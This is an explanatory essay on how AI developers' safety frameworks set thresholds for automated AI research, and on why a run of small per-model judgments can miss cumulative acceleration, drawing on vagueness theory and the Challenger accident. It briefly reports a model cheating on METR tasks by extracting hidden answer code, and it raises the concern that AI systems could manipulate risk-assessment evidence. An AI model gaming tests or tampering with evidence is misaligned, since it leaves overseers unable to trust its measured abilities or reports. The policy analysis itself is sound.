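# Gradual automation of AI research: setting a threshold when no single model crosses a line

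## How developers judge AI research automation, one model at a time

AI research automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves. That share has grown through many modest gains, and the companies that build the most capable models have had to decide when it becomes dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. All three list automated AI research among those capabilities, along with help making biological weapons. A framework's automated-research threshold is the level of this capability at which it requires stronger measures.

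Improving a model starts with an idea, perhaps a change to the network's design or a new source of training data. Someone turns the idea into code, and the team runs experiments, usually on small models first because large training runs are expensive. A researcher then works out whether any gain is real or an accident of the setup, and picks what to try next. Most ideas fail, so a team repeats this process many times for each improvement that reaches a released model. The team also spends much of its working day on chores such as cleaning data or restarting crashed jobs.

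AI systems took up coding first. Coding is easy to delegate and check because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Choosing which idea to spend a month of expensive computing on is harder to delegate, because the results come late and a good choice can still turn out badly.

Developers give quite different accounts of how far AI research has been automated. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google's assessors found that AI was taking over some components of the research while people remained involved, and that the end-to-end process had not sped up significantly. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's AI agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do. By that count, three quarters of the work is automated, but some of the agent-days probably go to tasks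 that nobody would have paid a person to do, and the count does not weight days by their importance.

A model's ability to do research also depends on its post-training and scaffolding. Post-training, the training and tuning done after the main training run, can teach the model to write better code or persist with a long task. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and other agents to work with. A developer can improve either one without starting a new main run, so the same underlying model may do noticeably more research in December than it did in June.

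### Why faster research counts as a danger

Automated AI research is a concern because it could speed up AI progress, even though writing training code does no direct harm in the way that explaining how to culture a pathogen can. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. Testing a model for a dangerous ability, building a filter against misuse and securing a data centre all take time. If two years of progress arrive in one, the people doing that work have half as long to do it.

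Anthropic argues that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring on every other threat in its policy, including novel chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems with goals of their own. Theft also becomes a greater concern because, according to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), someone who stole a model good at AI research could use it to build more powerful models with dangerous capabilities that the stolen one lacked.

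Once AI systems do much of a developer's research, they may also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. Anthropic therefore wants assessors at that stage to examine carefully whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence.

The same automation could speed up safety work, and OpenAI is counting on it. The first goal in its September 2026 post, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Whether that cancels the danger depends on which parts of safety work speed up. Experiments on a model's behaviour are much like other AI research and should speed up about as much, but building a secure facility or getting governments to agree on a rule probably won't.

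### Threshold, assessment, safeguards

The frameworks began as conditional promises, in which a developer names a capability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to particular protections if a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

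OpenAI went through the sequence publicly in 2026, for hacking rather than research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* reported that, after more testing, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The threshold worked in this case because there was one model, with an ability that testers could examine, and a decision to make about releasing it.

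Google DeepMind describes more of the steps. Assessors test a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. If the model falls below every threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable, and development and deployment go ahead. A model that reaches a research threshold needs adequate security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. It also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before any general release or high-risk use inside the company. Google lists automating AI research as an example of high-risk use. Further development does not have to wait for the safety case.

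Google treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, although it tests new versions further where it sees reason to. Its assessors also try to add the scaffolding and extra computing power that users are likely to add, so that they judge something close to the system people will run. The result is still a decision about whether one particular model crosses a threshold.

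For research automation, Google also allows itself to use evidence from its own research. With weapons or hacking, assessors have to guess what a determined outsider could do with the model. But Google doesn't expect any outsider to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can check whether its own research has sped up. This is sensible, and it already moves the assessment partly away from testing a model.

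Anthropic has loosened the promise. Since February 2026 its policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer binds itself to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI argued that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it noted that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting.

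### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's current threshold, in force since July 2026, is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires the company to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would see without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or more chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend is toward still greater acceleration.

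Developers often measure progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which a developer triples both the computation it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

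The current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated reference period is the acceleration factor. In this example the factor is the number of baseline years that one real year contains: a ninefold gain gives 1, a 27-fold gain gives 1.5, and an 81-fold gain gives 2. (The choice of reference period matters a good deal, and Anthropic has reworded its own more than once.)

None of this is the same as doubling what each researcher gets done, and Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to rule out that reading. An experiment that runs on the chips for a week still takes a week, however quickly an agent wrote the code, and a second good idea may add less than the first. So OpenAI's ratio of three days of agent work to each human day can't be converted directly into an acceleration factor, and the true factor could be far lower than that ratio.

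Once a model crosses the line, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to systematically check its models' behaviour and pursue unusually ambitious security projects. It promises to delay development and deployment, if necessary, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

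OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated either by a superhuman research agent or by a pace of model improvement, sustained for several months, that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. These levels may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was under way.

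Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, still its newest in late September, also has two levels, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google does not quantify "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google recommends tighter protection of the weights at the automation level than at the acceleration level, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt the stricter standard.

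### A yes or no about something that rises by degrees

Each of these thresholds requires a yes-or-no answer, but the share of research that AI does and the acceleration factor can both take any value. In Anthropic's worked example, a factor of 1.9 corresponds to a 65-fold gain in effective compute over the year, and a factor of 2 to an 81-fold gain. Only the second meets the test, though the two years would look much alike from inside the company and nobody can measure progress finely enough to tell them apart with confidence. Anthropic concedes some of this. Its threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that speed up the next round, and the company wrote in July 2026 that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

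A cut-off on a sliding scale works when it is clear what to measure, as with speed limits and exam pass marks. With research automation this is unclear, because the speed-up happens across a whole organisation, while developers usually judge a single model. Google sets a security level for the model in the same passage where it says it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Anthropic labels a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated-research threshold, but one of the two ways to cross it depends on the pace of AI progress, to which older models, new tools and changed working habits may all have contributed.

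The mismatch has already produced odd results. The independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and found it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In November, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compared two Anthropic documents. In the first, Anthropic said its newest model had not met the threshold, and in the second, dated a day later, it said the company had. Zinner saw no contradiction, because the first document was about a single model and the second was about where the company expected its research to go.

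## How automation gains build up without an obvious jump

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that a researcher does one after another, each taking a day. If AI takes over one task and finishes it instantly, the project takes nine days and the researcher works 1.11 times as fast, a change few people would notice. If AI already does eight of the tasks, the project takes two days. Handing over one more task again saves one day, but this doubles the researcher's speed because the project now takes one day instead of two.

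If a fraction f of equally weighted, sequential tasks takes no time, the project takes 1 − f of its original time, and work speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The last column of the table instead assumes that each automated task takes a fifth of the time a person would need.

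| Share of tasks automated (f) | Speed if automated tasks take no time | Speed if they take a fifth of the human time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.27 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.57 |

In the middle column, the first five steps double the speed from 1 to 2, while the single step from f = 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 to 10. In the last column, that same step adds only 29%, because the automated tasks now take up most of the remaining time. If automated tasks take a fraction r of the human time, the speed is 1/(1 − f + rf), which cannot exceed 1/r. The limit in the last column is therefore 5, even with every task automated. If r is zero, there is no limit, which is one reason to treat the removal of the last human bottleneck as a special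 event.

The figure of a fifth is only an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but a developer also has to count failed attempts and the time people spend checking. The formula also simplifies real projects. Some tasks run in parallel, so speeding one up may not finish the project sooner, and researchers do more of whatever has become quicker.

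Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model succeeded on one-hour software tasks only about 80% of the time, and those tasks were better defined than most research. Todd guessed that researchers could automate less than half of their work with it, so they would speed up less than twofold unless they switched to projects that could use huge amounts of basic engineering.

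*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports the one direct measurement of the gain from one model to another. In its pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up removed 45% of the human time still required with the older model. The experiment covered one well-defined task with an easily measured result, so the figure may not apply to research in general.

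### Labour is only one input

The table describes research labour, but AI progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If training computation keeps growing at its old pace, all of the extra growth in effective compute has to come from better algorithms, which Cotra estimates would have to improve two to three times as fast as before.

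Finding better algorithms takes people to think of ideas and chips to test them. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, which would mean the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace would then take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times. Because researchers find the easy improvements first, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty.

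In the instant-automation version of the table, a fourfold labour gain corresponds to automating 75% of the tasks, and a ninefold gain to 89%. Automating half of a developer's research labour would double the labour gain, but algorithms would improve only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress would speed up by less. Most of the visible acceleration would come later, even if the later steps automated no more tasks than the earlier ones. But if automated tasks still took a fifth of the human time, labour could never rise more than fivefold, and overall progress might barely double even if every task were automated.

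Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, increasing total research effort and so producing more capable AI. Davidson observes that a moderate rise in capability has recently brought a large rise in labour, which is consistent with the lower rows of the table. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later.

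### What time horizons show

Nobody outside a developer can observe f directly. The best-known public series measures something related, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model can complete on its own with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. An AI agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The professionals start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task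 is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models. The first four rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) |
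| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's series in November 2026 with results on a new set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, compared with about an hour on the older tasks in March 2025. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase a year, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

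The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon estimated for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. An error that affects every task alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, but one that grew with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

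### Why the measurements are getting harder

Models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate of progress. The January revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the underlying models had not changed.

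Models also cheat on tests, which makes their time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

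The November update added tasks that require judgement and are hard to score automatically. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such work would probably fill the last rows of the task-share table, so a long horizon on programming tasks does not imply a high f.

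Evidence from ordinary work also suggests caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, at 80% reliability, were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. These results concern how much a model can do at a given time and do not show whether that amount grows evenly, although Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

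### Evidence against a smooth climb

The straight line on METR's chart may be partly a product of the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the curve METR fits makes a steady doubling almost automatic once each new model solves an extra task or so, especially when developers are training for similar tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the growth over time is an empirical finding, which they don't dispute. I think their argument is stronger, but their own results make the growth harder to interpret. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, thirty-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical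 on the chart.

The clearest break in the trend came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine the exact shape.

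The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Large investments have not always produced large jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought much bigger training runs and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) might bring very fast progress in 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 revision, predicted that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning used up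 a larger share of computing budgets. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, so that slowdown had not yet appeared.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The argument over whether it was a jump depends on a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, using a statistical method that jointly estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Unlike an hour of human work, a point has no meaning outside the index, but the index covers a much wider range of tests than METR's tasks do. Anthropic calculates an internal version, AECI, which includes its own benchmarks.

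On Anthropic's version of the chart, Mythos Preview looked like a jump, and Todd read it as showing about six months of progress in two. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores, and the size of the acceleration depended on where the second line began. When it began at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it began at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of more than four. The larger increase depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

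Outside estimates, however, put the model at about 161 on Epoch's public scale, roughly on the existing trend for the whole industry. These estimates convert Anthropic's own scores, so they are not an independent test. They also compare the model with the industry's trend rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic had been lagging on the index, so a model could be far above the company's own trend while only catching up with the industry.

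Mythos Preview may also have risen above the earlier AECI trend because of its size. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. A developer that makes an unusually big increase in training computation gets some of its future gains early and cannot keep repeating the increase. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend, which fits this explanation.

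Research automation probably contributed little to the jump. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt put the true gain nearer 1.6 times, which Todd calculated would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold. The people who built Mythos Preview also had to use earlier, weaker models. Anthropic interviewed them and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

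By November there was a longer record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the year in which Mythos Preview appeared. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was roughly twice the earlier rate of progress, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is close to the smaller of Anthropic's two figures and well below the larger one. The extreme pace between February and April was therefore temporary, but Anthropic's progress did not return to its old rate.

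### Uneven steps on a smooth line

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it should grow to about 1.6 times its length in two and a half months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon about 2.3 times as long. The step may not be unusually large, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, the central estimate for Opus 4.5. (Both models attempted largely the same tasks, so their order is more certain than the separate intervals suggest.) Whether Opus 4.6 is above the trend also depends on the success rate required. Todd found it slightly above the trend at 50% success, and on it or slightly below at 80%.

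A smooth trend can therefore include individual steps that are half or twice the expected size. Developers release models at different times, so one company's large step often offsets another's small one, and charts of the frontier omit models that fail to advance it. Steps many times the usual size would be hard to hide, and the public record contains no clear example apart from the arrival of reasoning models.

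A lasting change in the rate of progress is harder to spot than a single large step, because it takes several more releases to show that the new pace has held. METR suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up the year before, but it had only six data points. Its January 2026 revision supported the faster trend. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow almost sevenfold in the ten months between those dates.

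## How a run of small judgments can miss a large change

An assessor who compared each model released over those ten months with the one before it could reach a sensible verdict every time and still miss the sevenfold rise. This can happen for three reasons. The threshold may be vaguely defined, the measurements may be too rough to detect a single step, or people in the organisation may get used to each exception. A developer can have all three problems at once, but they need different remedies. A sharper definition doesn't make the measurements more precise, and fixing both won't stop people from getting used to exceptions.

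### The heap and the model

Philosophers have argued about vague words since antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the usual candidate for first stating the puzzle is Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. For a heap of sand, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

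- One grain of sand is not a heap.
- If some number of grains is not a heap, adding one grain does not make it a heap.
- Therefore a million grains of sand are not a heap.

The conclusion follows from applying the second premise 999,999 times. The same argument works for AI models:

- Model 1 is below the bar for dangerous research automation.
- If a model is below the bar, a slightly better model is below it too.
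- Therefore every model in the series is below the bar, however capable the last one is.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, since early language models plainly could not automate research. Most of the argument is over the second, the tolerance premise that a small change never affects whether the word applies. This premise is hard to reject because doing so seems to mean that adding one grain of sand can turn something that isn't a heap into a heap.

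The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never matters, then a single grain is a heap. Similarly, if we start with a model that obviously automates research and assume that one small difference never matters, then every earlier model crosses the threshold too, including the weakest. Since the same premise supports both this conclusion and the opposite one, it gives no reason to be lenient.

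In practice, though, developers always start with the safe models. Philosophers describe a "forced march" version of the heap paradox, in which a speaker classifies each item in turn. The speaker denies that one grain is a heap, then feels bound to say the same of two grains, then three, and so on. An assessor who judges releases one at a time is in much the same position. Dorothy Edgington describes a similar everyday case, the "mañana paradox", in which it never matters whether someone does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow. A developer could put off an expensive security project from one release to the next in the same way.

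### What the theories mean for someone who has to decide

Epistemicists hold that the tolerance premise is false. They think a heap begins at an exact number of grains and a model crosses the bar at an exact point, but that nobody can find out where these boundaries lie. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of this view, argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, through a relationship too complicated for anyone to work out. Even epistemicists admit that their view is counterintuitive.

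Their theory is still useful to an assessor. Williamson argues that knowledge of this kind needs a margin for error, so an assessor can know that a model is below the bar only if slightly better models are below it too. Close to the boundary, a verdict of "below" may be correct, but only by luck. An assessor who wants to know therefore has to stop giving that verdict some way before the boundary, rather than wait for proof that a model has crossed it.

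Supervaluationists also reject the tolerance premise, but they don't believe in a hidden boundary. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) considered all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. He counted a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable meanings of "dramatic acceleration" set the threshold anywhere from 1.5 to 3 times the old rate of progress. Then a factor of 1.2 is definitely below the threshold and a factor of 4 is definitely above it, but the claim that a factor of 2 is a dramatic acceleration is neither true nor false.

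Whichever acceptable meaning someone picks, some model in the series is the last one below the bar. The tolerance premise is therefore false on every acceptable meaning, and so false. But which model is last depends on the meaning, so no particular model is definitely the last. Fine suspected that the premise is tempting partly because any particular cut-off looks arbitrary. He compared it with the claim that if some number of straws doesn't break a camel's back, one more won't either, which is false because the back does break at some number, however arbitrary that number looks.

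Critics find it odd to say there is a last model below the bar when no particular model is definitely the last. Someone who has to act can choose a meaning without solving that puzzle. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, argues that rational people in this position have to choose arbitrarily, but that their choice constrains what they may choose later. A developer could reasonably set its bar at 1.5 or 2.5. On Williams's view, if it chose 2.5 in spring, it could not move the bar to 3 in autumn, when its own factor had reached 2.6, merely because 3 had also been an acceptable choice.

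Degree theorists allow a sentence to be partly true. "This model is below the bar" might be completely true of the first model, half true of one in the middle and completely false of the last. If its truth falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100 steps, it falls by 0.01 at each step. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, when the second part of an "if … then" sentence is less true than the first, the whole sentence falls short of 1 by the difference. Each step of the argument, "if this model is below the bar, then so is the next", is therefore 0.99 true. This explains why each step looks harmless, even though the losses add up to 1 after 100 steps.

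For a decision-maker, this theory suggests raising protections by degrees too. It fits something like the share of research that AI does more naturally than the other two theories, but it needs numbers that it doesn't supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further objection that some things vary in several ways at once. Two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness without either being redder. Likewise, if a new model writes better code than its predecessor but chooses worse experiments, there may be no single scale on which to place them.

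Diana Raffman suggests another reason people accept the tolerance premise. When someone considers two neighbouring items together, it is right to give them the same verdict. People confuse this with the claim that the two items would deserve the same verdict if considered separately, which doesn't follow. An assessor who always compares a new model with the previous one could easily make this mistake.

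None of these theories determines which number a developer should choose. Silk (2019) argues that the choice between theories of vagueness affects legal theory and practice less than people often think, and the same is probably true of safety frameworks. A safety team can reject "it's only slightly better than the last one" as proof that a model is safe without deciding which theory is right.

### Steps too small to count

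Replacing a vague word with a number doesn't help if the number applies to each release separately instead of to their combined effect. Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger protections whenever a release makes a "notable" difference to the speed of research, defined as 10% or more. Ten releases follow, each of which speeds up research by 8%. The developer correctly finds that none of them was notable, even though together they speed up research by well over 10%.

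But the gains multiply. Research runs 1.47 times as fast as at the start after five releases, almost exactly twice as fast after nine, and 2.16 times as fast after ten (1.08 to the tenth power). That is a total increase of 116%, compared with the 80% that adding the percentages would give. A lower threshold of 5% would catch these releases, but eighteen releases of 4% each would still double the speed without reaching it. The policy fails because it compares each release only with the one before, while the danger depends on the total increase in speed.

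This example involves nothing vague and assumes the developer measures everything perfectly. Real measurements are rough, which creates a separate problem. Suppose the developer's estimate of its research speed can be wrong by 10% in either direction. When it compares one release with the next, the true ratio is 1.08, but its calculation could give anything from 0.88 to 1.32, so it can't tell whether research sped up. When it compares the tenth release with the starting point, the true ratio is 2.16 and the calculation gives something between 1.77 and 2.64, so even the lowest possible result is a large increase.

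A team could honestly report "no clear change since the last release" ten times, but it would be wrong to treat those reports as evidence of "no change". The public evidence on AI models is imprecise enough for this to matter, since an 8% improvement would fall within METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

More participants in an experiment, or a longer record of past projects, can solve this problem by narrowing the range enough to detect an 8% gain. Better measurement could not have established where "notable" begins if the policy had left the word undefined.

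### When each step is worth taking

Even a decision-maker with a clear scale and accurate knowledge can take too many small steps. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person attached to a device that passes an electric current through the body. A summary on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2011) gives the device 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Each setting raises the current too little for the person to feel the difference, but some of the high settings cause excruciating pain.

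Once a week the person may move up one setting in exchange for $10,000, but may never move back down. Because the next setting feels the same as the current one and brings in more money, accepting seems reasonable every time. Someone who accepts every offer ends up in agony with $10 million, and would gladly give back the money to return to setting zero.

The sorites argument fails because one of its premises is not fully true. In Quinn's puzzle, all thousand preferences can be genuine, and the person can try out the settings each week and knows exactly what lies ahead. The mistake is to assume that someone who prefers each setting to the one before it must also prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0, when in fact the person prefers 0. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's view that most people are in a similar position. One more bite of food gives pleasure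 and makes no visible difference to a person's figure, but very many bites change it visibly.

Quinn's answer was that the person should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But on reaching that point, say setting 200, the person would still prefer to be at 201 with another $10,000, and standard theories of rational choice don't allow people to turn down what they prefer all things considered.

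In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) considers one approach, which asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. New information would be a good reason, such as discovering that the high settings hurt less than expected. Another offer of $10,000 is not new information, because the person expected it when making the plan. By the same reasoning, a developer should move its threshold if it learns that the danger is smaller or larger than it thought. The value of the next model is not a reason to move it, because the developer knew when it set the threshold that later models would be valuable.

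Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, a developer can't try out the later stages first, so it has to choose a stopping point without knowing where the serious harm begins. Other developers are also automating their research, so stopping alone may not prevent the harm, which gives a developer a reason to continue that the self-torturer doesn't have. *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) discusses Quinn's argument alongside puzzles about actions that do a tiny amount of harm to each of many people. An industry could have both problems if each company takes small steps and regards its own share of the danger as negligible.

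### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the solid rocket boosters, failed. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, traces the accident to a decision made in 1981. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings but found some after a flight that year. They analysed it, thought they had fixed the cause and judged the risk acceptable. The O-rings were undamaged on the next flight.

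Over the following years the engineers accepted more and more damage. Their tests indicated that a second ring would hold if the first failed. Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the records in the US National Archives, writes that each decision seemed "correct, routine, and insignificant" at the time. She calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly reinterpret a departure from the standard as acceptable until it no longer looks like one. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements and kept flying instead of redesigning the joint.

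Vaughan found that the people involved in the shuttle launch had mostly followed the rules. This is more worrying than the explanation in early press coverage, which blamed managers for knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. *System Effects* explains how the evidence misled them. When an undamaged flight followed a damaged one, the problem seemed solved. When unusual conditions caused the damage, those conditions seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, it seemed normal for the shuttle.

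NASA also had a four-level review process, and 150 people took part in one of the reviews. But the reviewers depended on the same project engineers for their information, so each level added more people but little independent evidence, and the reviews confirmed the original judgment.

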